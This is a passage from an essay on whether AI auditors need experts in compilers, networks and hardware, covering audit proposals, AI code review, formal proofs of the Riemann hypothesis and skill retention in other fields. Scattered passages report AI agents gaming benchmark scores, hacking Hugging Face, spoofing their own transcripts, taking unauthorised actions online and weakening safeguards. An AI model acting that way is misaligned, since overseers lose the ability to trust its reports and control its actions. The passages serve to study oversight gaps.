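These cases may be well known because an expert happened to find something interesting. When an ordinary test catches an ordinary bug, someone usually fixes it without writing about it. The cases therefore can't show what share of faults in AI systems require lower-layer knowledge, and it may be small.

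This is a good objection, but the selection also works in the other direction, because undiscovered faults don't get written about. A commenter on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) thanks Freund for being lucky enough to notice something odd and curious enough to look closer. If the backdoor's author had avoided the slow step that caused the delay, the backdoor might not have been found.

Systematic searches depend less on luck. Yang and colleagues' random programs exposed bugs in every compiler they tested, and Google found faulty cores regularly enough to estimate how common they were. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined thousands of attempts by AI agents to speed up programs, including GPU kernels, and used tasks hidden from the agents to check whether better scores meant better programs. Such work shows that lower-layer faults and gamed scores are more than a few isolated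 cases.

A systematic search can also put a bound on how serious any missed incidents might be. After missing an incident the first time, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for closer review, and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. The search didn't depend on an expert happening to notice something, but it could find only what left a trace in the transcripts.

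None of these searches measures how often a real audit would fail for lack of a specialist. To find out, researchers could plant faults at different layers of a test system and give it to audit teams with and without lower-layer specialists. If both kinds of team did equally well, that would be evidence against premise 4.

Until somebody does this, we can look at what the experts contributed in each case. Only the xz backdoor clearly depended on an expert to suspect that something was wrong. In most of the other cases the expert found the cause, which somebody has to do however the fault comes to light. Experts were seldom needed to notice the fault itself. Users noticed that Claude had got worse, anyone could see that identical prompts gave different answers, and application engineers saw the missing data.

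An auditor can often leave the explanation to the company, since the company may have good reason to find the fault itself, as Anthropic did with its compiler bug. But an auditor who has to decide whether to believe the explanation needs to understand it. Premise 4 therefore applies to less audit work than it first appears to. Auditors need lower-layer knowledge to judge a company's account of its own systems and to look for faults that produce no obvious symptoms.

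### Who has these skills outside the companies

Outsiders did some of the best work in these cases, but they were not professional auditors. Freund worked for Microsoft, Beyer for OpenAI and He for Thinking Machines Lab. Much of the expertise was still inside the technology industry, as one would expect if expertise is concentrated. Beyer worked for a competitor of the company whose claim was in doubt, which is fine for a social media post but would be awkward in a formal audit.

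They also had access to what they needed to examine. Sakana had published its code, the xz packages were public, and Thinking Machines used an open model. Anthropic's code and servers were private, so no outsider, even a compiler specialist using Claude in August 2025, could have found its compiler bug in the same way. An auditor needs expertise as well as access. The Air Force officer who reviewed the B61 bomb had the right to see the tests but lacked the expertise to judge them.

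Brundage and colleagues describe a small group of private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute is unusually large, with more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Most evaluators can still only send prompts and read the answers. As of January 2026, companies had rarely, if ever, given them training data, model internals or even basic documents about how a model was trained and deployed.

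This limits what evaluators can do about the faults described above. Brundage and colleagues list interface bugs that appear only after hours of testing, updates to a model in the middle of an evaluation, and providers who switch without notice to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are busy. Evaluators have little ability to verify such a switch.

Companies have allowed much deeper access after serious incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three contributors, two from METR and one contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says they spent six days on site without payment, and that the agents had exchanged more than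 70,000 messages. If the three had split the messages and spent ten seconds on each, reading them all would have taken each person about 65 hours, or nearly eleven hours a day. They presumably didn't try to read them all, but three people can't also inspect the network, the operating system and the scoring code in any depth.

Noze adds that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. If an agent can falsify the record of what it did, investigators need other evidence, such as network logs, and someone who can read it.

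METR's agreement with Anthropic about the test-environment incidents is more generous. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers a wide range of transcripts, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Eight weeks should be enough time to bring in a specialist if METR can find one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute reported the incident openly, but even a large technical staff evidently doesn't prevent every such problem.

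### What the 2026 proposals ask of auditors

Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan for improving AI audits. They propose four levels of assurance, and each level requires much more lower-layer work than the one before.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can see | Work on the lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Very little |
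| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of computer use | Confirming that the audited model is the one in use |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything about the models, with continuous monitoring | Accounting for computer use and detecting undisclosed training |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All systems, with inspections at short notice | Verifying the hardware, including taking samples apart to look for tampering |

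The authors describe the costs as very uncertain. They want level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. They could find dangerous abilities in a model, but would probably have missed nearly all the lower-layer faults described above. Level 2 looks more promising because auditors would develop statistical signatures to recognise a model from its answers. With these, they might have caught the requests that Anthropic sent to the wrong servers, but perhaps not the compiler bug, since Brundage and colleagues say there has been little research on whether such methods can detect changes to the software that runs a model.

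The plan covers auditors' expertise in less detail than their access. It requires deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggests that auditors could earn special endorsements in subjects such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. None of the suggested endorsements covers compilers, GPU kernels or computer hardware, although level 4 would be impossible without people who understand them. A security specialist might understand networks and operating systems, but probably not how a TPU rounds numbers. The plan also omits the gradual loss of human skills from the risks auditors should examine.

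Qualified people will be hard to find even for the subjects on the list. Fortune (2026) describes the supply of qualified auditors as a problem in its report on AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that will run pilot projects and says it isn't really trying to be the auditor. The EU's code of practice helps with access, since companies whose models could pose systemic risks are expected to let outside evaluators test those models for free. But using a model doesn't let evaluators see the compiler or give them the training to understand it.

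Brundage and colleagues allow some ways around the shortage. A lead auditor could hire specialists for part of an audit, and recent employees of AI companies could take on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This would let auditors borrow lower-layer expertise from the industry, but it would also make them somewhat less independent. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academic researchers as auditors. This could bring in people who study compilers and processors and have no stake in the companies, if someone recruits them.

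## Can AI tools and formal proof replace the missing experts?

Premise 5 is that nothing will replace the missing experts in time. But an auditor who can't find a compiler specialist can instead ask an AI model, or ask the company for a formal proof, which a computer can check. Both options have become much more realistic in the past two years.

### What current models can do in the lower layers

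OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without a person stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share finished this way rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

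That code is part of the serving software, so agents did worst in one of the layers where auditors most need help. The 25 percent figure is a limited guide to auditing, though, because an auditor has to understand existing serving code, which may be easier than writing it. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the figures don't isolate the agents' ability. And since the overall rate doubled in seven months, the 25 percent may soon be out of date.

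Models already find real faults in the lower layers. In *AI meets Cryptography*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe running an AI auditing tool on CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. They confirmed seven bugs, which the library no longer contains. The most serious one stored whole numbers in a 64-bit format meant for fractions. That format keeps only about sixteen digits, so it turns 9,007,199,254,740,993 into 9,007,199,254,740,992. An auditor would need to know how computers store numbers to suspect this bug.

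Some of the models' work goes beyond bug-finding. Anthropic reports that its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affects systems in use, but few specialists could have produced them.

### AI reviewers in the Linux kernel

During the development cycle for Linux kernel release 7.0, the maintainers of the networking code ran AI review on every submitted change. *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (Kicinski, 2026) describes how it went. Jakub Kicinski is one of the two maintainers who sign off the most changes in the whole project, so this is an expert's view of the tool.

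Kicinski viewed the AI reviews favourably because they caught many valid problems, especially in error paths, the code that runs only when something has gone wrong and that people seldom test. Judging by eye from internal graphs, Kicinski estimated that the reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting about 13 percent of the time. When Torvalds released 7.0 in April, he suspected that AI would "keep finding corner cases for us for a while", as LWN's *The 7.0 kernel has been released* (2026) reports.

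The main frustration was that the reviews were not repeatable. A developer would fix every problem the AI had raised, submit the change again and receive different complaints. Kicinski's explanation is that the AI can generate endless possible problems and explores them in a somewhat random order. The average series of changes went through 2.24 versions before acceptance, up from 1.96, although the figure for single changes fell slightly.

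This system depends on experts. Chris Mason, a veteran Linux kernel developer, keeps improving the AI's instructions, and maintainers try to screen its reviews before developers act on them. It lets a few knowledgeable people do more, but it has not been tried without them.

AI review could also reduce the number of experts. Kicinski's main concern was that it might discourage people from reviewing, and human reviews declined slightly in that cycle. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single cycle that ran over Christmas and had 20.9 percent fewer changes than the previous one. But Gan and Gan's model predicts the same effect, because a better automatic checker gives an organisation less reason to keep its people in practice.

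### The lost origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

AI might also recover knowledge that people have lost. In October 2026, an internal version of Claude did this for some cryptography that much of the web relies on.

When a browser connects to a bank, it checks the bank's identity with a digital signature, often one based on a type of equation called an elliptic curve. In 2000 NIST published a set of standard curves that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. Each of the main ones came with a seed, an arbitrary 20-byte number. Anyone can put the seed through a scrambling function and derive part of the curve from the result, which shows that the NSA did not choose that part directly. But an agency that secretly knew how to break a few rare curves could have tried one seed after another until one produced a curve it could break.

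The people who made the seeds couldn't settle the matter. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who recalled scrambling a joke message along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The colleague who wrote the code didn't remember the details either. Solinas died in 2023, and later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a prize for the answer. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) gives the prize as $12,288, tripled if the winner gave it to a non-profit.

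Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the joke. Claude found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA's program had started from the computer's clock.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, gives enough detail to follow this for P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The generator starts from the number 871,696,354, the Unix timestamp for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and each 20 bytes of its output is tried as a seed. The 876th seed gives a valid curve that NIST never published, and the 1,842nd is the seed of P-256.

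A match like this can't be luck. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 pieces for every second would mean about 630 billion attempts. A 20-byte number has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, so the chance that one of those attempts would match a particular seed by accident is about 4 in 10³⁷.

The discovery also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Two other cryptographers had described a technique for steering towards a weak curve that needed 70 bits of freedom, or about a billion trillion seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had barely 30 bits, even if it could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates:

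63,072,000 × 16 ≈ 1 billion

Valsorda found no good reason why the program skipped about half of the seeds that seem valid. Owen (2026) adds in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that nobody has explained most of the base points, the fixed starting points that each standard specifies for calculations on its curve.

In this case, AI made up for lost human knowledge. The human knowledge that survived was a hindrance, because it had sent earlier searchers looking for a joke. But Claude recovered a fact, and it could do so because the published seeds were an exact record of what the lost program had produced. The Fogbank workers left no such record of their judgement. The Anthropic team also had ten people, including Steve Weis, who had already researched the history of the seeds and knew what would count as an answer.

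### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Valsorda could be sure of the answer without trusting Claude, because he could check whether the numbers matched. Formal proof allows the same kind of check on much larger results.

In a language such as Lean, a proof starts from an exact statement of what it should show. Lean breaks the argument into elementary steps, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, rejecting the proof if any step fails. Even if the author, the author's AI and all the tools that filled in the details were careless or dishonest, someone relying on the result only has to trust the core program, a few basic assumptions called axioms, and their own understanding of the statement.

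In November 2026 this method passed its largest test so far. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If true, it tightly limits how irregularly prime numbers can occur. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published no paper with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish the code.

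The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof passed each one.

1. The statement has to be right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof.
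2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code has to prove that particular statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. The proof must not exploit a bug in the core program. Several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it too.

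A dishonest author could also add the hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026) looked for this in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers went through the whole proof in less than half an hour. Rubinstein (2026) got the same results on another university's computers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and later confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines, which someone reading a line a second could finish in under three days.

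However, they might not understand it. Two days after the release, Cornelißen (2026) observed in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody yet understood the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three companies' AI tools, but the second draft, at 265 pages, still took thirteen steps on trust. People therefore knew the result was true long before they could explain why. An auditor can often accept that, but would need the explanation to predict what might go wrong after a change.

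### What a proof leaves to people

A computer can't check whether a formal statement means what people intend it to mean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines this problem for the Riemann proof, whose main statements take up twenty-odd lines. Some of them cover a wider family of functions than the original hypothesis, and the wording comes from Alpöge's own files. The wording has to be exact. In two places, replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would make the statement false, because some of these functions equal zero at points on the boundary.

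A mistake like that would probably be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. The zeta function never equals zero at points whose first coordinate is greater than 1. If someone had accidentally written the hypothesis to cover only those points, it would have been trivially true, and every checker would have accepted the proof.

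A proof about software depends on a description of the computer that runs it, and that description may be wrong, as happened with CompCert. The proof may also cover less of the program than users assume. In 2026 a researcher announced two vulnerabilities in libcrux, a cryptography library that its makers had described as formally verified.

Consider what a proof could have done about some of the faults described earlier.

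| Fault | What a company could try to prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler bug in Claude | The fast method picks the same top tokens as an exact one | The chip may round differently from its description |
| Sakana's GPU kernels | Each program calculates the right answer from its inputs | It may still be slow |
| Backdoor in xz | The source code does only what it should | The released package may contain other code |
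| Faulty processor cores | The program is correct on a healthy chip | The chip may be faulty |
| Test machines online | The intended network settings block all outside addresses | The machines may have other settings |

Formal proof would have helped most with the compiler bug. The fast method wasn't exact, so Anthropic's engineers would have failed to prove that it was, and might have found out why before any user noticed. But to write a useful statement to prove, someone would have had to know that the compiler could mix 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Writing proofs used to be a large part of the work. Now that AI can write millions of lines of proof, more of the difficulty is in deciding what to prove, which for the lower layers requires people who understand them.

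Nobody can expect to state in twenty lines what it means for a model to be honest, either. Proof is much better suited to the software around a model, where people can often specify exactly what should happen.

### Who checks the checker?

If people can't judge an AI's work, they can have a second AI check it, but then somebody has to judge the second AI. A program can check a proof, but somebody has to check the program. The objection is that this chain of checks can only end with a person who can judge something unaided, and the profession is losing such people.

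This problem is less serious when a check is easier to judge than the thing it checks. An AI's review of a Linux kernel change may not be, since a maintainer has to understand the change to know whether the review is right. But to trust the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, people need to trust only a core program of a few thousand lines and a very short statement, both of which they can read.

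Even there, Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the checks on a proof that Claude had helped to find. An agent that misreported the results could have misled them, though that seems unlikely for a mathematical proof, and dozens of other people repeated the compilation. But agents do sometimes interfere with checks. EconoTimes reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

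There are several replies to the regress objection, and the elliptic-curve seeds are a good test of them.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People had wondered about the seeds for years, but confirming the one for P-256 requires generating only 36,840 bytes of output, in 1,842 pieces of 20 bytes each. Valsorda wrote a program to do this and announced the result within two days of Anthropic's claim. However, the match did not show whether the curves were safe, which was what people cared about. To judge that, Valsorda had to know how someone might plant a weak curve and work out how much freedom the NSA had had. A programmer without this background could have confirmed the match without knowing what it meant for the curves' safety.

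People can also compare independent tools. Valsorda wrote a separate program in another language, Go, so a bug in Anthropic's code would probably have made the two programs disagree. As a stronger check, both programs had to reproduce numbers that NIST published in 2000, long before any language model could have influenced them. Auditors rarely have such a reliable reference to compare an answer with.

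A few experts could check a sample of the work, which is a good way to find common faults but can easily miss rare or deliberate ones. Confirming the seed for P-256 would have shown that Claude had the right method, but the other seeds would still have needed checking, because the NSA could have made that one honestly and searched for a weak one for another curve. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of coding ability, are broken. An expert who examined ten tasks at random would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one broken task (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). By contrast, someone sampling Anthropic's hacking tests would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six attacks on real systems that the first search found.

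### Models that make the same mistakes

Comparing tools works only if they don't all make the same mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

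These studies used test questions rather than compiler faults, so the exact figures may not carry over. The networking maintainers' experience is more direct evidence of which mistakes repeated reviews can fix. Because the AI explored problems in a random order, a second review could catch what the first had missed. But Kicinski also noticed that the agents rarely consulted the documentation, including the descriptions of the functions a change used. Agents with that habit would tend to miss the same misuse of an interface however many times they reviewed the change.

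Two reviewers who each miss one fault in five together miss only one in twenty-five if they err independently. Suppose instead that they are AI models and that half of each one's misses are blind spots they share, which means 10 percent of all faults. Each reviewer then misses about 11 percent of the other faults at random, and together they miss

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent. With a hundred such reviewers, the figure would still be 10 percent. But if the two AI reviewers work with a human expert who also misses one fault in five, and whose misses are independent of theirs, the share of missed faults falls to about 2 percent (0.11 × 0.2).

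The expert in this example is no better than either AI, but is valuable because they make different mistakes. Human expertise could therefore remain useful even after models become better at auditing than people. This works only if the expert thinks independently. An engineer who learned the layer from an AI's explanations, or who starts by reading the AI's diagnosis, may well miss the same problems the AI does.

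An error can also spread when models build on their own work. In October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the next day the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Public scrutiny worked quickly, but it depended on people who were able and willing to check the results.

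### When reports cost more to check than to write

The people who check security reports are easy to overwhelm, as cURL's maintainers found before they stopped paying for reports in January 2026. Many of the AI-written reports they received described flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, said fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability.

A false report took minutes to produce and might have earned its author money, while the maintainers had to read the code to refute it. Suppose, using invented figures, that three maintainers each spend an hour on every report. If one report in twenty is real, they spend 60 hours for each real flaw. If 87 percent were worth reading, as with Kicinski's AI reviews, they would spend about three and a half hours for each one worth reading. The gap is large enough to matter, although the comparison somewhat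 overstates the advantage of the AI reviews, since a comment can be worth reading without identifying a security flaw.

The difference seems to come less from AI itself than from how people used it. In late 2025 a security researcher used AI tools to find problems in cURL and sent the maintainers a list that led to dozens of fixes. The researcher knew enough to choose good tools and judge their output. Many of the people hoping for a payment lacked that knowledge and left the maintainers to judge the output for them.

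An auditor without a lower-layer specialist is in a similar position to those people. An AI tool might give the auditor a list of fifty possible faults in a company's serving software, and the company might dismiss forty as harmless. If the auditor can't tell which dismissals are justified, the company's engineers still decide the outcome of the audit. A specialist on the team could use the same list to save weeks of searching, and might be able to serve several audits. Premise 5 therefore seems to overstate how many experts auditors will need, but it seems right that they will need some.

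## How fields with rare failures keep expertise alive

Premise 5 also fails if people can keep the expertise from disappearing. Nuclear power, aviation and nuclear weapons all need people who can deal with events that almost never happen. All three fields try to keep those people in practice, but they differ in how much practice they require and how well anyone can tell whether it works.

### Reactor operators spend one week in six training

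According to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an operator at the controls of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their federal licence active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning.

Ordinary shifts don't teach anyone to handle an emergency, so operators also follow a training programme that starts again at least every two years. They must pass a written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year. The regulations list 27 procedures and faults to practise. Twelve come up every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The rest come up every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system. Operators can use a simulator for anything they can't do at the plant. (With the regulator's approval,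 a plant may replace the list with training based on an analysis of the job.)

Training nuclear plant operators takes a lot of time. Southern Nuclear's *National Safety Month* (2021) describes 18 months of initial training, followed by one week of training for every five weeks of work. A plant that wants five operators at work therefore has to employ about six.

Bainbridge predicted that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, and the nuclear industry seems to agree. The American Nuclear Society notes in the foreword to its simulator standard that plants now routinely run without interruption from one refuelling to the next. Operators therefore get less experience from the plant itself and need more from the simulator.

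The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks the training. Under its *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), inspectors watch operators at work and in training every year, and do a longer inspection every two years. The inspections are planned to average about 82 hours a year at a typical site. At least one member of the inspection team must be a qualified examiner for the site's make of reactor. If half or more of the operators fail an exam, the NRC may review the whole training programme.

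The yearly test is direct evidence of whether each operator can still respond to a fault. It doesn't show how much of that ability comes from the training, because every operator must train and there is no untrained group for comparison. Simulators are also limited to faults that somebody thought to program, while an auditor may be looking for one that nobody has imagined.

The requirements may change soon. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that the NRC wants to remove outdated rules for both existing and new plants. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the operator licensing rules among those under revision, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final version. The NRC's separate new rules for advanced reactors still require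 an exam at least every 24 months, according to eCFR.

### Pilots get advice about flying by hand

American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and must pass regular checks. Pilots and their airlines mostly decide how much they fly by hand the rest of the time.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been encouraging pilots to do more manual flying for over a decade. Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* mentions safety alerts on the subject from 2013 and 2017. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* describes a working group that was concerned about pilots' declining knowledge and skill and put manual flying first among its 18 recommendations. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) then collected recommended practices on manual flying, managing automation and monitoring the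 aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, the FAA gave loss of control in flight as one reason for the guidance when the draft came out.

This is guidance, and AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* described the draft as not prescriptive. The FAA has had to repeat its advice, which suggests that voluntary practice had not solved the problem. None of these documents provides evidence that pilots are more skilled at airlines that follow the advice. The study of Boeing 747 pilots described earlier also suggests that flying by hand is not enough, because the pilots' thinking skills had suffered more than their manual control.

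Still, this kind of practice takes little extra time or equipment. A pilot can fly by hand in good weather on a scheduled flight, without a simulator or a week off. An engineer could similarly work through an ordinary bug without AI now and then, when nothing urgent depends on it.

### Weapons designers work without explosions

Nuclear weapons designers have a harder problem. The United States stopped testing weapons by exploding them in 1992, so its designers can no longer check their judgement against the result of a test explosion.

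Smaller experiments partly replace full nuclear tests. HSToday describes experiments about 1,000 feet underground in which scientists study plutonium without setting off a nuclear explosion. The NNSA is building an instrument called Scorpius to take a series of X-ray images during these experiments. Designers can compare the measurements with their simulations' predictions, which gives them some of the correction that full tests used to provide.

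Maintaining old warheads doesn't give people practice at designing new ones, so in 2015 Congress set up a "stockpile responsiveness" programme, in which staff work through the stages of creating a weapon and experienced people pass on what they know. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 602* requires the government to update its plan for the stockpile every year, and the plan must cover this programme, the workforce and readiness to test again. Unlike the nuclear regulations for operators, the law doesn't set a minimum number of hours for each designer.

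The evidence is weakest here because the laboratories can test only parts of a designer's judgement without a nuclear explosion. The laboratory directors must independently assess whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing, and critics object that the laboratories have an interest in the answer. GAO notes that many of the special facilities are decades old, and that a major review in 2022 recommended a plan to revitalise the facilities and the workforce. Practising design also doesn't preserve manufacturing knowledge, as the Fogbank case showed.

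Auditors of AI systems have an advantage over weapons designers. Someone can plant a fault in a test system, ask an auditor to find it, and then reveal the answer, all without putting anyone at risk.

### Drills and on-call work in software

Software companies already have some of these habits. Their engineers usually take turns being on call, which means responding when a service fails. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends that each engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter, partly to keep them in touch with the live system. This resembles the reactor operators' minimum number of shifts, except that a company can drop the practice at any time.

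Some companies also cause failures deliberately. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. This mainly tests the software, though. If the service recovers by itself, as Netflix intends, the engineers may get no practice diagnosing failures.

A role-playing drill is closer to a reactor simulator. One engineer describes the symptoms of an old failure, a colleague says what they would check next, and the first engineer tells them what they would have found. Google calls its version the Wheel of Misfortune.

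Either kind of drill could include failures in the lower layers. A trainer could set a low thread limit in the operating system, as in the AWS failure of November 2020, or simulate a processor core that gets one calculation wrong. Participants should start from the symptoms a user would see, because much of the skill is recognizing which layer to suspect.

Companies have good evidence that drills expose weaknesses in their systems. But there don't seem to be any controlled trials of whether drills make engineers better at diagnosing a new fault, or how quickly any benefit fades.

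### When AI handles the incidents

On-call work keeps people in practice only if they handle incidents, and companies are starting to give that work to AI. Google's *AI in SRE* describes developing autonomous agents for complex on-call duties.

People who run large services took up Bainbridge's argument again in 2026, this time about AI. InfoQ (2026) reports a discussion of the "leftover principle", a version in which AI handles routine incidents and leaves engineers with fewer, harder ones. Uptime Labs, which sells practice in handling incidents, adds that people may join an incident only after the AI has been working on it, without knowing what led up to it.

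Great Circle (2026) argues that when AI takes over troubleshooting, engineers lose their familiarity with a system almost immediately, while their skill at structured debugging fades more slowly. An engineer with that familiarity, having investigated a service last week, may notice that something looks different today. If this is right, a yearly drill might maintain the debugging skill but would do little for familiarity with a system that changes every week.

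Even PagerDuty, which sells incident management software and has an interest in automation, accepts part of the argument. It expects AI agents to reduce the number of incidents people handle, but warns, "You will lose the 'easy' reps that teach you how to resolve incidents."

Having fewer incidents to handle also benefits engineers, who are woken less often at night to restart servers. None of these writers measured a loss of skill. They infer it from Bainbridge and from experience, and Uptime Labs has a financial interest in companies believing that skills are being lost.

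Replacing the lost practice might not take much time. In an invented example, eight engineers used to share 40 incidents a year, or five each. AI now handles 32 of them, which leaves each engineer with one. Four half-day drills a year would make up the difference and take each engineer two days, or about 1 percent of working time. But the drills would have to be realistic, and someone who understands the system would have to write them.

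### Which measures have evidence behind them

| Measure | Status | How often | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators' requalification | Required by law | Test every year, written exam every two years | Measures each person's performance, but has no untrained comparison group |
| Manual flying beyond the minimum | Recommended | No fixed interval | Research on which skills fade, but not on whether the advice works |
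| Weapons design without tests | Required by law as part of a national plan | Plan updated every year | Experiments check parts of the designers' predictions |
| On-call turns | Company policy | Once or twice a quarter at Google | Mostly experience |
| Failure drills | Company policy | Varies | Expose faults in systems, but the effect on skill is largely unmeasured |
| Asking AI for explanations instead of finished code | Recommended | No fixed interval | Better quiz scores, but among people who chose to work this way |

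None of these measures has been tested well enough to show whether it preserves lower-layer expertise. The nuclear system comes closest to a model because it regularly tests the skill it is meant to maintain. Software companies could do the same by having engineers work on an unfamiliar fault without AI once a year and recording how far they get.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, the main law on human oversight of AI, requires much less than this. It sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, stop it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

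The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The same regulation also weakened companies' more general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures that support such learning.

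The two articles don't mention compilers, networks or any other lower layer, and they set no hours, intervals or tests. For most overseers this is reasonable. A recruiter who checks a hiring tool's recommendations needs to know when it tends to be wrong, and would gain little from studying GPU kernels. But the Act also treats some AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, and a person overseeing such a system might well need to understand networks. The deployer decides what competence is "necessary", so an organisation that has lost its network experts may not realise it needs them.

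Engineers can also be aware that they rely too much on AI and still be unable to do anything about it. For example, they may know that an AI's diagnosis could be wrong but have no way to check it.

### Why companies leave training to others

Many companies will probably run drills without a law requiring them, because drills are cheap. But training a new specialist costs much more, and the company that pays for it may not get the benefit.

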